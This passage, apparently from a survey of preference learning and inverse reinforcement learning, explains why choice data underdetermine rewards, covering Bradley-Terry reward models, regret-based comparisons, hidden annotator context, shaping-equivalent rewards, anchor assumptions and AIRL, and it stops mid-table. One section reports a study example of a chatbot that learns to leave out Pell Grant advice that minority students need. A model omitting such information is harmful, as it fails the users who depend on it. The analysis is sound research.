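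Similarity also matters when there are only two options. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) points out that the standard models of pairwise choice impose strong transitivity. If $x$ beats $y$ at least half the time and $y$ beats $z$ at least half the time, then $x$ must beat $z$ at least as often as it beats $y$. Suppose customers split evenly between tea and coffee, and nearly all choose tea with a free biscuit over plain tea. Strong transitivity then requires nearly all of them to choose tea with a biscuit over coffee, yet a biscuit would persuade few coffee drinkers to switch. People almost always take the biscuit because the comparison is easy, even though little is at stake. So a frequency near 100% may reflect either a large difference in value or an easy comparison.

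### Where strength of preference comes from

Suppose annotators prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, and B to answer C 73% of the time. In the logistic (Bradley-Terry) model, the utility gap between A and B is the log of the odds, $\log(0.73/0.27) \approx 0.99$. The gap between B and C is the same, so A is ahead of C by about 1.99 and should win 88% of the time. If we instead assume normal errors and measure utility in standard deviations of the difference between two errors, each gap is 0.61 and A should beat C 89% of the time.

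| Assumption about errors | Gap between A and B | Predicted share for A over C |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.99 | 88% |
| Normal | 0.61 | 89% |
| Share rises in a straight line with the gap | 0.23 | 96% |
| Random utility alone | undetermined | 46% to 100% |

Comparisons of A with C would quickly refute the straight-line model. But distinguishing 88% from 89% with reasonable confidence would take about 4,000 comparisons, even if we knew the two 73% figures exactly. Random utility alone predicts very little about how often A beats C. At one extreme, 46% of annotators rank the answers ABC, 27% BCA and 27% CAB, so A beats C only 46% of the time.

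The logistic and normal models measure utility gaps in different units, and rescaling doesn't make their utilities agree. Suppose café customers choose tea over coffee 73% of the time and coffee over juice 95% of the time. With juice at 0, the logistic model gives coffee a utility of 2.94 and tea 3.94, while the normal model gives them 1.64 and 2.26. Now consider a mystery cup that has a 74% chance of being tea and is otherwise juice. Its average utility is 2.91 under the logistic model, slightly less than coffee's, and 1.67 under the normal model, slightly more than coffee's. The two models therefore imply opposite choices, even though both fit the original frequencies perfectly. We could ask the customers to choose between the coffee and the cup, but then we would be using the gamble to measure their utilities instead of the noise in their choices.

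The logistic and normal models also diverge when options are far apart in value. If A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and so on down to F, the logistic model predicts that A loses to F about once in 145 comparisons. The normal model predicts about once in 900. Anyone who trains a system to find answers far better than the ones people have compared is relying on a model's predictions for these large gaps.

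The frequencies also depend on the amount of noise. Suppose two annotators have the same values, but one makes errors twice as large. When the careful one picks A over B 73% of the time, the careless one picks A only 62% of the time and seems to care half as much. There may also be no noise at all. If 73% of the annotators firmly prefer A and 27% firmly prefer B, the 73% measures how many annotators prefer A, not how strongly they prefer it.

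### Errors that can explain anything

*Quantal response equilibrium*, a theory of noisy choice in games, can fit almost any behavior if its errors are only loosely restricted. In such an equilibrium, each player maximizes payoff plus a random error and correctly anticipates how often the other players take each action. The theory fitted laboratory results so well that in 2004 Camerer, Ho and Chong proposed it as the new benchmark in place of Nash equilibrium, in which players make no errors. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) examined how much evidence a good fit provides. They proved that for any finite game, and any behavior in which every action has some chance of occurring, there are errors with a mean of zero that make the behavior an equilibrium. This holds even if the errors must be independent across actions, or if they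 may be correlated but must all have the same distribution.

Their construction also works for one person choosing alone. Suppose tea is worth 3 to a customer and juice 0, but she takes juice nine times out of ten. She could still be maximizing the true utilities plus unbiased, independent errors. Suppose she evaluates tea without error, and her error about juice is $+4$ with probability 0.9 and $-36$ with probability 0.1, which averages zero. Juice then seems to be worth 4 nine times out of ten, which is more than tea.

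If the errors must have the same distribution, let both be uniform between $-20$ and 20. Let the error about juice be the error about tea plus 4, minus 40 if that sum is above 20. Juice seems better whenever the error about tea is below 16, which again happens 90% of the time.

If the errors are independent and identically distributed, this customer's behavior is impossible, because she would have to choose the better of two drinks at least half the time. Softmax is stricter, because when the payoffs are known, only the amount of noise can vary, so the frequencies of three actions must lie along a curve. Haile and colleagues note that every application they knew of had assumed independent and identically distributed errors for convenience, usually with softmax. The success of those applications therefore supports the theory only to the extent that the extra assumptions restrict behavior.

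In experiments the researcher sets the payoffs, but someone inferring a goal doesn't know them. When payoffs are unknown, even softmax fits any positive choice frequencies from a single menu, because their logarithms can serve as utilities, as they did for noisy policies. The theory becomes testable only when the observer holds something fixed across menus. Haile and colleagues recommend restricting how errors can change across related games, and *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2016) develops a formal test that uses data from at least two related games. Allowing systematic mistakes rather than random ones would give the observer even more freedom to fit the data.

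### Reward models and the constant for each prompt

Developers usually train a chatbot's reward model with Bradley-Terry. An annotator sees a prompt $x$ and two answers, $y$ and $y'$, and the model assumes that she picks $y$ with probability

$$P(y \text{ over } y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\{-[\,r(x,y) - r(x,y')\,]\}}.$$

If we add any function $c(x)$ of the prompt alone to the reward, both answers' rewards change by the same amount, so the difference between them and the predicted comparison stay the same. For example, two drafts of a poem could score 102 and 101 instead of 2 and 1, while the scores for answers to a tax question don't change. More comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't determine $c(x)$. If the answers to a prompt fall into two groups that nobody compares with each other, we can also add a different constant to each group's rewards and fit the observed comparisons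 equally well.

The missing constants are harmless when developers use the reward to train the chatbot to give better answers. The usual training objective rewards high scores and penalizes departures from a reference policy $\pi_0$, with a weight $\lambda$ on the penalty. Its solution is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_0(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y'|x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\lambda}}.$$

Adding $c(x)$ multiplies the top and the bottom by the same number, which cancels.

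The constants matter when somebody compares scores across prompts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) works through an example with engines like Zurcher's. Keeping an engine is worth 1.0 at low mileage and 0.2 at high mileage, and replacing it is worth $-0.5$ at either. The example uses direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model and computes an implied reward from the trained policy as $\lambda \log(\pi^*/\pi_0)$. The implied reward for keeping the engine is 0.24 at low mileage and 0.30 at high mileage. Within each state, the advantage of keeping over replacing is exactly right (1.5 and 0.7), but anyone who used the implied rewards to judge which state is better for the owner would get the answer backward. A developer who discards every conversation that scores below some threshold, or who averages scores by topic to find the chatbot's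 weakest subject, runs the same risk. The constants also matter if an agent's actions affect which state it faces next.

Annotators could supply the missing information by comparing answers to different prompts, though it isn't obvious what they should base the comparison on.

Reward gaps between answers to the same prompt are less certain in practice than the theory suggests. The log-odds formula requires the frequency with which annotators prefer one answer to the other, and when only one annotator has compared them, that frequency can only be 0% or 100%. The reward model gets a figure like 73% by pooling comparisons that it treats as similar. The estimated strength of preference therefore depends on which comparisons the model pools, as well as on the shape of the error distribution.

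### Summed reward or regret

For robots and other agents that act over time, annotators often compare two short clips of behavior. Learning from their answers requires an assumption about what makes one clip better, and the standard one is that people add up the rewards in each clip and choose between the totals by softmax. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that this is often wrong. In one example, the first clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall and ends just before the crash. The second shows a car escaping the wall with a scrape. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so the first has the higher total, but most people would prefer the second.

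They propose that people judge a clip by its *regret*, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best ones available:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \left[\, V(s_t) - Q(s_t,a_t) \,\right].$$

A clip has zero regret if every action in it is optimal, and any mistake makes the regret positive. The first driver should have braked, while escaping with a scrape was the best the second driver could do.

Knox and colleagues prove that if people choose between clips by regret, and we have unlimited comparisons of every pair, then any reward function that fits the comparisons has the same optimal policies as the true one. The clips with no regret are the ones that no other clip beats, so the comparisons show which actions are optimal in each state. This result is weaker than identifying the reward function, and it assumes that the annotators can already recognize optimal behavior.

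If people go by total reward instead, the comparisons can fail to reveal the optimal policy in three ways:

- The annotators may make no errors. Suppose an agent can play safe for 0 or take an even gamble between winning and losing 10. It should gamble if a win is worth 11 and play safe if it is worth 9. In both cases people rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, so their answers are the same. Noise would help here, because the frequencies would show which gap is larger.
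- The task may end sooner or later depending on what the agent does. If each step costs 1 until the agent reaches a goal, it should hurry. Adding 2 to every reward leaves all comparisons between clips of equal length unchanged, but now each step earns 1, and the agent should avoid the goal forever.
- Each clip may contain only one step, as in the standard training of chatbots. The comparisons then contain no information about how heavily to discount the future.

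To see how people actually judge, Knox and colleagues taught workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to drive a delivery van around a grid, earning or losing money for things like coins, roadblocks and hitting a sheep. The workers then compared pairs of clips. After dropping people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. They scored each theory by its average log loss on comparisons held out of the fitting, where lower is better and guessing gets 0.69. Total reward got 0.62 and regret got 0.57. These scores correspond to giving the worker's actual answer a probability of about 54% and 57% on a typical comparison, so regret predicts individual answers better than total reward does, but still weakly.

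The advantage carried over to the policies derived from the learned rewards, mainly when data were scarce. With about 180 or more human comparisons, both theories always led to nearly optimal driving. With fewer than 100, regret did so more often. In 100 randomly generated versions of the task, with simulated annotators who followed whichever theory was under test, regret did better at every dataset size. The human experiment favored regret in one respect, because the workers had learned the rewards and practiced the task. People can't judge a clip by its regret if they can't tell good actions from bad ones, as a novice at chess often can't.

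### Pooling annotators who disagree

A reward model usually learns from many people at once without knowing who made which comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects the annotators' answers but is missing from the model's input *hidden context*, including who the annotator is and what instructions she had. They proved that when there is hidden context, Bradley-Terry ranks answers by *Borda count* if it has unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and can give each answer any score. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. The quirks that voting theorists have found in this rule therefore also apply to the learned ranking.

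Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers ABC and 40% rank them BCA. A's Borda count, its average win rate against the other answers, is 0.6, because it beats each of them 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C 100% of the time, so its count is 0.7. The reward model therefore scores B above A, even though most annotators prefer A to B. If nobody had included C in the comparisons, the model would have scored A above B. In this case we could at least tell from the data that something was wrong, since the fitted model predicts that A beats B 42% of the time, and the true figure is 60%. The majority could also change the result by lying. If the annotators who favor A claimed to rank C above B, B's Borda count would fall to 0.4 and A would score highest.

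Borda count can also rank answers differently from average utility. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for poorer students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which greatly harms the few who need it. Suppose 80% of students prefer other content by 1 unit of utility, and 20% prefer to hear about the grant. If the second group gains 2 units from hearing about it, leaving it out is better on average. If they gain 20, leaving it out is much worse. The comparisons split 80 to 20 in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that sees only anonymous comparisons can always rank answers by average utility, even with unlimited data. Bradley-Terry does rank them correctly when individual departures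 from the average are independent and have the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because students differ far more about the grant than about most topics.

To detect hidden context, the researchers trained reward models that estimate a spread of utilities for each answer. They used a public dataset in which some annotators had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. One measure of hidden context is the share of the variation in utility that the answers themselves account for, which was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons alone, and 0.53 for the two combined. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time when trained on helpfulness, 4% when trained on harmlessness,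 and 25% when trained on both. One of the new models scored the harmful answer higher 32% of the time. Scoring each answer by a pessimistic estimate from its spread reduced this to 13% without changing the model's accuracy on helpfulness.

This is useful as a warning, but the estimated spreads shouldn't be taken literally. The method treats the utilities of two answers as independent draws, but an annotator judging harmlessness applies that standard to both. Anonymous comparisons don't reveal which judgments go together, as Fishburn's two populations showed, so the method has to assume which ones do.

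Restricting the reward function to a weighted sum of an answer's features can make matters worse. Rawat presents a 2024 theorem by Ge and colleagues showing that Bradley-Terry can then rank one answer above another even though *every* annotator prefers the second. Borda count never does this, because an answer that everyone prefers to another wins at least as often against each rival. Rawat's version has two features, which we can call detail and warmth. 60% of annotators value both equally, while the other 40% dislike detail and don't care about warmth. One answer is slightly less detailed than another and somewhat warmer, so both groups prefer it. But most of the other comparisons involve large differences in detail, and the pooled fit puts nearly all its weight on that feature, which gives the warmer answer a lower score. Rawat simulated this 30 times with between 5 and 2,000 comparisons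 for each pair of answers. As the number of comparisons grew, the share of runs in which Bradley-Terry ranked the warmer answer lower rose to 100%.

Rawat also reports a 2025 result by Gölz and colleagues, who prove that fitting a single Bradley-Terry reward to users with different preferences unavoidably loses some welfare.

Recording who made each comparison would let a developer see which preferences go together and fit a separate reward to each group. It wouldn't show how much the Pell Grant matters to the students who want to hear about it, compared with how much it bores the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model trained on numerical ratings learns average utility, while one trained on comparisons doesn't. But the students would have to rate on a common scale of utility, and their choices can't establish one.

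## How far does behavior over time determine a reward function?

Under softmax choice, how often a café customer takes tea over coffee shows the difference between her utilities for the two drinks. How often Harold Zurcher replaced engines at a given mileage shows only the difference between $Q(s,\text{replace})$ and $Q(s,\text{keep})$, and each $Q$ is the month's reward plus the value of everything that follows. To infer his reward function, an observer has to separate these two parts, which she can't do from his behavior alone, however much of it she sees.

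### With unlimited data

Cao and colleagues point out that if an agent keeps returning to every state and sometimes takes every action there, an observer with a long enough record can learn both its policy $\pi(a|s)$ and the dynamics $p(s'|s,a)$ to any accuracy. Suppose she also knows the discount factor $\beta$ and the noise level $\sigma$, and that the agent has correct beliefs about the dynamics, so that only the reward function is unknown.

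If she divides the softmax probability of one action by that of another in the same state, the denominators cancel. Taking logs gives

$$\sigma \log \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a'|s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a').$$

So she learns the differences in $Q$ between actions in each state, but not the level of $Q$, which she would need one more number per state to determine. A convenient choice for that number is $V(s) = \sigma \log \sum_a \exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}$, the value of state $s$ to a softmax agent, because $\sigma \log \pi(a|s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$.

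Now let her make up a value $v(s)$ for each state. Adding it to $\sigma \log \pi(a|s)$ gives a full set of $Q$ values, and subtracting the discounted value of the next state leaves a reward:

$$r(s,a) = \sigma \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, v(s').$$

Cao and colleagues prove that, whatever values she made up, an agent with this reward will follow exactly the observed policy, and the states will have exactly those values. We can check this by substitution. If the next states have the values $v$, then $Q(s,a) = \sigma \log \pi(a|s) + v(s)$. Since $v(s)$ is the same for every action in the state, it cancels from the softmax formula, which returns $\pi$. The value of the state is $v(s) + \sigma \log \sum_a \pi(a|s)$, which equals $v(s)$ because the probabilities sum to 1.

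If $r$ is the true reward, we can therefore write every other reward that fits as

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, h(s') - h(s),$$

where $h$ is any function of the state. The extra terms have no effect on behavior because they cancel over time. The agent gains $h(s')$ for reaching a state, discounted by one period, and pays it back in the next period. The only term left over is $-h(s_0)$ for the state where the agent started, and it can't do anything about that.

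With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the observer has $nk$ rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy contains only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, and $n$ unknowns remain. If she sorts Zurcher's mileages into 90 bands, she must find 180 rewards from 90 replacement probabilities.

Reward models for chatbots also left one unknown number per prompt, and a developer could add any constant to the scores for one prompt without changing the others. But here, a bonus for every action in one state would draw the agent toward that state, so the rewards for actions that lead there would have to fall to keep its behavior the same.

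### A machine with two buttons

Suppose a machine has two states, A and B, and two buttons. "Stay" keeps the machine in its current state, and "move" switches it to the other one. The agent gets a reward of 1 in each period it starts in B and 0 in each period it starts in A, whichever button it presses. The discount factor is 0.5. An agent that makes no errors moves from A to B and then stays. State B is worth $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 2$, and A, which is one step away, is worth $0.5 \times 2 = 1$.

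If we use these values as $h$, pressing "stay" in A gets a new reward of $0 + 0.5 \times 1 - 1 = -0.5$. The full list is:

| State and button | True reward | Equivalent reward |
|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | −0.5 |
| A, move | 0 | 0 |
| B, stay | 1 | 0 |
| B, move | 1 | −0.5 |

The equivalent reward is 0 for the button the agent should press and −0.5 for the other. If the agent makes errors, with $\sigma = 1$, both rewards still imply the same behavior, which is that it presses that button 62% of the time in each state.

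Now suppose an electrician swaps the wires, so that "stay" switches the state and "move" keeps it. An agent with the true reward, once it knows about the change, presses "stay" in A to get to B and "move" in B to remain there. An agent with the equivalent reward still loses half a point for pressing "stay" in A or "move" in B, and it has no other reason to care which state it is in. It therefore presses the other button in each state, which takes it to A and keeps it there.

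This may seem to contradict a well-known theorem. Engineers often give a learning agent extra rewards as hints. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows that *potential shaping*, which adds $\beta h(s') - h(s)$ whenever the agent goes from $s$ to $s'$, preserves the optimal policy under all dynamics. Apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, no other change is guaranteed to do so.

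Potential shaping depends on the state the agent reaches, whereas our equivalent reward depends on the button it presses. We could also have described the −0.5 as a penalty for ending up in A. An agent with that penalty would correctly keep avoiding A after the swap. With the original wiring, the penalized buttons were exactly the ones that led to A, so no amount of observation could have shown which description was right. Rawat and Rust therefore warn that rewards in the family $r_h$ can imply different behavior once the dynamics change.

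### The log-probability reward

If the observer gives every state a value of zero, the formula reduces to $r(s,a) = \sigma \log \pi(a|s)$. This is the reward we met earlier, which rationalizes any noisy policy but seems only to restate it. Rawat and Rust show how it relates to the true reward:

$$\sigma \log \pi(a|s) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s') - V(s).$$

The log-probability reward therefore scores each action by its total consequences, relative to the value of the state in which the agent took it. Because these scores already include future consequences, an agent can maximize them without looking ahead, which is why they fit every policy. But the future consequences they include are those under the old dynamics. In the machine at $\sigma = 1$, the scores are −0.47 for the better button and −0.97 for the other, which is the equivalent reward in the table minus a constant.

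### An agent that makes no errors

We learn even less from an agent that always takes the best action. For each state, we learn only that $Q(s,\pi(s)) \ge Q(s,a)$ for every other action $a$. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* analyzes the case where the reward depends only on the state. All actions in a state then earn the same immediate reward, so the observed action must lead to states that are, on average, at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. These conditions are linear inequalities in the rewards. Amin and Singh note that the rewards satisfying them form a convex polytope, so any average of two rewards that fit also fits.

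For the machine, the inequalities imply only that being in B is worth at least as much as being in A. A reward of a million for B fits as well as a reward of 1. If a softmax agent presses the better button 62% of the time, we can infer that the gap between the two rewards is exactly 1, provided that its reward depends only on the state and we know $\sigma$. If we don't know $\sigma$, we can infer only the ratio of the gap to the noise.

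### Fixing one reward in each state

Since one unknown remains per state, economists often assume that they know the reward of one action in each state, called the *anchor action*. Hotz and Miller (1993) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002) developed this approach. Writing $a_s$ for the anchor in state $s$, we have

$$V(s) = r(s,a_s) - \sigma \log \pi(a_s|s) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a_s)\,V(s').$$

This is one linear equation per state, and because $\beta$ is below 1, the equations have exactly one solution. The term $-\sigma \log \pi(a_s|s)$ is large where the agent rarely takes the anchor, because an agent that usually passes up an action with a known payoff must have a better option. Once the observer has $V$, she gets $Q$ from the choice probabilities, then subtracts the discounted value of the next state to get the remaining rewards.

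Suppose she knows that pressing "stay" earns 0 in A and 1 in B, and sees the agent press it 38% of the time in A and 62% of the time in B. At $\sigma = 1$, the equations give $V(A) = 1.95$ and $V(B) = 2.95$. These are higher than the noise-free values of 1 and 2 because a softmax agent's values include a term for the noise. From $V(A)$ and $V(B)$, she correctly infers that "move" also earns 0 in A and 1 in B.

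But suppose she assumes that "stay" earns 0 in both states. She now infers that the agent gets 1 for pressing "move" in A and −1 for pressing it in B. This fits the observed behavior and sounds plausible, since the agent seems to like moving to B and dislike leaving it. But if somebody swaps the wires, she will predict that the agent goes to A and stays there, pressing "move" repeatedly to earn 1 each time. Her one mistake, about the reward for staying in B, also gave her the wrong reward for moving out of A, because that action leads to B.

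Researchers disagree about how seriously to take this assumption. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls it a normalization rather than a restriction, while Rawat and Rust say it is "far from innocuous". Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, say an arbitrary anchor is fine for someone who wants any reward compatible with the observed policy. That seems right, but such a person could have copied the policy instead. For anyone who wants to predict what the agent would do in new circumstances, "normalization" is misleading. Unlike giving juice a utility of zero, which affects no prediction about the café, giving "stay" a reward of zero in both states led to the wrong prediction about the machine.

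Part of the assumption is harmless. In the lecture note's Zurcher example, the anchor is replacement and its payoff is the cost of a new engine. If the observer gets this cost wrong by \$1,000 at every mileage, all her estimated rewards will be off by \$1,000, which changes no prediction as long as the decisions go on forever. An error in the price therefore does no harm if replacement costs the same at every mileage or she knows how the cost varies. Suppose old engines tend to be replaced after they fail on the road, which adds the cost of towing and stranded passengers. Replacement then costs more at higher mileage, and she will get the running costs wrong if she assumes that it doesn't.

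The analyst can't use Zurcher's replacement records to check the rewards she assumes for replacing an engine. Whatever she assumes, some rewards for keeping the engine will reproduce his policy exactly. She has to justify her assumption with other evidence, such as invoices.

### Restricting the form of the reward

The other common remedy is to assume a formula with few parameters. For example, an economist might assume that running costs are proportional to mileage and that replacement costs a fixed amount. This leaves two numbers to estimate from 90 replacement probabilities. Unlike an anchor, the formula is testable, because most possible lists of 90 probabilities don't fit any choice of the two numbers.

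Assuming that the reward depends only on the state works in a similar way. In the machine, this assumption identifies the reward up to a constant. It also implies that the agent presses the better button equally often in A and B, because in both states it is choosing between being in A next and being in B next. If the agent moved out of A 62% of the time but stayed in B 90% of the time, no reward on states alone would fit. This would refute the formula, but the agent might still be maximizing a reward that depends on the buttons.

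Passing the test doesn't prove the formula right, since the equivalent reward produces the same 62% in both states even though it depends on the buttons. A state-only reward doesn't always solve the problem either. If every door in a building leads from a red room to a blue one or the reverse, an agent spends every other period in a red room whatever it does. Its choices can show which red rooms it likes best, but not whether it prefers red rooms to blue. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 theorem by Kim and colleagues that rules out this kind of periodic structure for maximum entropy models.

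Another approach is to prefer simple rewards. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for rewards that are sparse, meaning mostly zero, or that have a low-rank structure. Many real goals are probably sparse. For example, a delivery robot may get its reward only at the customer's door. But sparsity won't always narrow the candidates to one reward. In the machine, every reward that fits has at least two nonzero entries, and six have exactly two. These six include the true reward, the equivalent reward and the reward from the wrong anchor, so sparsity can't distinguish between them, even though they have different implications for the rewired machine.

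### How patient is the agent?

So far the observer has known the discount factor. If she doesn't, the problem gets worse, because the log-probability reward fits the policy at any discount factor. This reward gives every state a value of zero, so an agent that never thinks ahead can have exactly the same policy as one that plans for decades.

Restricting the reward to depend only on the state doesn't necessarily help. In the machine example, the agent's preference for the better button then depends on the discount factor $\beta$ times the reward gap between B and A. If the agent presses that button 62% of the time at $\sigma = 1$, this product is 0.5. The discount factor could be 0.5 with a gap of 1, or 0.1 with a gap of 5.

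To separate the two, the observer needs something that changes the future without changing the present, or the reverse. Suppose she knows that a coin is worth the same to the agent whenever it arrives and that it affects nothing else. Offered a coin now or nothing, the agent takes the coin 88% of the time. Offered a coin next period or nothing, it takes the coin 73% of the time. At $\sigma = 1$, the log odds of 1.99 and 0.99 equal the coin's value and that value times $\beta$, so $\beta$ is about 0.5.

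Abbring and Daljord (2020) studied restrictions of this kind, in which the researcher knows that certain rewards are equal. Each restriction gives an equation whose only unknown is the discount factor. But when a choice has consequences over many periods, more than one discount factor may solve the equation. Rawat and Rust add that the result requires rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs about the dynamics are correct. If the agent doubted that the delayed coin would arrive, it would look impatient.

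Cao and colleagues show that an observer can typically identify a reward up to a constant by watching two agents who share that reward but have different known discount factors. Watching two agents with the same reward under sufficiently different dynamics can also be enough.

### Maximum entropy and adversarial methods

Machine-learning researchers have mostly dealt with the problem by choosing one of the many explanations that fit. The standard method for noisy demonstrations goes back to *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart and colleagues, 2008). To model how people drive, an engineer lists features of a route, such as length and number of left turns, and looks for a policy whose average feature totals match the drivers'. Many policies do, so she picks the most random, or highest-entropy, one.

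Rawat and Rust explain that, in the version Ziebart and colleagues published in 2010, the answer is a softmax policy whose reward is a weighted sum of the features. The algorithm finds the weights by repeatedly revising a guess, much as Rust found Zurcher's costs. It raises the weight on any feature the drivers collected more of than the guess implies, and lowers the weight on any they collected less of. The result matches the maximum likelihood estimate an economist would compute from the softmax model.

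The entropy principle thus selects a policy, but only the list of features can identify the reward. If the engineer includes a separate feature for every action in every state, she again can't tell the rewards in the family $r_h$ apart. If she uses a short list, she is making the same kind of assumption as the economist who takes running costs to be proportional to mileage, and she will be wrong in the same way if drivers care about something that isn't on the list.

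Adversarial methods train two models against each other. One learns to distinguish the expert's actions from those of an artificial agent, and the agent learns to act so that the first model can't. In an early version, generative adversarial imitation learning, the resulting reward depends on the dynamics of the training environment. *Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2018, tries to remove this dependence. It builds the score for going from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ out of two parts:

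$$f(s,a,s') = g(s,a) + \beta h(s') - h(s).$$

When training succeeds, $f$ equals $\log \pi(a|s)$ for the expert's policy. So the method first recovers the log-probability reward and then has to divide it into a reward $g$ and a shaping term defined by $h$. If $g$ can depend on the action, the division isn't unique, since $g = \log \pi$ with $h = 0$ is one valid division.

Fu and colleagues proved that AIRL recovers the true reward up to a constant if the dynamics are deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the engineer restricts $g$ to the state as well. The example of the red and blue rooms shows that the states must also be suitably connected. Under these conditions, the machine's scores of −0.47 and −0.97 imply that $h(B)$ is 1 more than $h(A)$, and therefore that $g(B)$ is 1 more than $g(A)$, which is correct. Determinism matters because $\log \pi(a|s)$ doesn't depend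 on which state the agent lands in. If the same action can lead to states with different values, $h(s')$ varies when the score shouldn't, and the split between $g$ and $h$ is only approximate.

The method can work well when these conditions roughly hold. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. The imitation-learning agent failed completely, while an agent trained on AIRL's reward developed a new way of crawling. But Rawat and Rust add that the conditions rarely hold in economics, where people usually care what they do as well as where they end up. For example, a reader who pays for a chapter may reach the same page as one who waits for it to become free, but has less money afterward.

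### Why readers quit

Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026), in *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, applied AIRL to a case much like this, using 15 months of reading and payment records from a platform that publishes fiction in episodes. Readers could continue a story or quit, and their choices depended on the price, the wait and the text itself, which the model included in the state. To identify a reward that depends on actions, Lee and colleagues used quitting as the anchor. The documentation for a software version of the method, econirl's *AIRL-Het*, lists the assumptions that quitting earns a reward of 0 in every state and that the state after quitting has a potential $h$ of 0.

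Under these assumptions, if quitting is worth zero, then $V(s) = -\sigma \log \pi(\text{quit}|s)$, so the share of readers who quit at a given point reveals how much they value the rest of the story. Suppose that readers can only continue or quit, that $\sigma$ is 1, and that $\beta$ is 0.9 per chapter. If 10% quit just before chapter 12 and 1% quit just before chapter 13, the rest of the story is worth 2.30 at the first point and 4.61 at the second. Reading chapter 12 has a $Q$ of $2.30 + \log 0.9 = 2.20$, which includes the discounted value of reaching chapter 13, $0.9 \times 4.61 = 4.14$. Subtracting that value leaves a reward of about −1.95 for reading chapter 12 itself, which suggests that readers dislike the chapter but read it to reach what comes next.

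That conclusion depends on the anchor being right. If chapter 12 ends on a cliffhanger, and anyone who quits there suffers 2 units of frustration, then the low quit rate before chapter 13 makes the rest of the story seem worth more to readers than its actual value of 2.61. The reward for reading chapter 12 becomes about −0.15, so it is hardly a chore, and the reward for chapter 13 falls by 2. The quit rates are the same in both cases, but the difference matters to an editor deciding which chapter to rewrite.

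Lee and colleagues found that two groups of readers, one that mostly pays and one that mostly waits, account for most of the reading and nearly all of the purchases. They calculated that free access to some episodes can increase a reader's later purchases. According to Rawat and Rust, Lee and colleagues recommend charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free, because free access helps readers who are willing to pay get past the weak ones. Rawat and Rust also report that a model fitted to the control group in a field experiment accurately predicted the treatment group's behavior. This is good evidence for the model's forecasts, but perhaps not for its anchor. Two equivalent rewards remain equivalent if we subtract the same payment from both, so a model with the wrong anchor could predict the response to a new price just as well.

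The effects of changes in the dynamics are harder to predict than those of changes in the rewards, even with a correct anchor. econirl tested its version of the method on simulated readers with known rewards, for whom quitting really was worth zero. The policies it computed from the estimated rewards fell short of the best ones by at most 0.015 after a change in the rewards and by up to 0.119 after a change in the dynamics.

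## When does the remaining ambiguity matter in a new environment?

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that models fitted to people's past decisions poorly predict the effects of a new government policy, because people will decide differently once the policy changes. Economists call this the Lucas critique, and Cao and colleagues give it as a reason to infer rewards instead of copying behavior. A copy of Zurcher's old policy, for instance, would not adjust if the price of engines changed.

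But an inferred reward can fail in the same way. In the two-button machine, the equivalent reward fitted the agent's behavior perfectly but predicted the wrong buttons after an electrician swapped the wires. The rewards that fit a softmax agent's behavior differ only by a shaping term built from an arbitrary function $h$ of the state, so we can trust a prediction if it is the same for every $h$.

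### Predictions that every fitting reward shares

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, worked out which predictions about changed circumstances are the same under every reward that fits the data. They call any prediction about changed circumstances a counterfactual, and those that meet this condition identified.

Adding a known amount to some of the rewards is the simplest case. Suppose Zurcher's supplier offers a \$500 rebate on every engine. If we add \$500 to the reward for replacement in two reward functions that both fit his records, they still differ by the same shaping term. The dynamics haven't changed, so the term still cancels over time and both functions predict the same response. The argument also works if an action becomes unavailable, since the rewards for the remaining actions still differ by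 the shaping term.

It doesn't work for percentages. Suppose a firm pays 10 to enter a market. From the next period on, it can stay and earn its sales margin minus a fixed cost of 1, or leave and sell its equipment for 8. Staying out earns nothing, and the discount factor is 0.9. An economist can measure the sales margin but none of the other three numbers, and the firm's decisions determine only two of them. She might therefore set the resale value or the fixed cost to zero and estimate the rest:

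| | Truth | Resale value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 10 | 2.8 | 19 |
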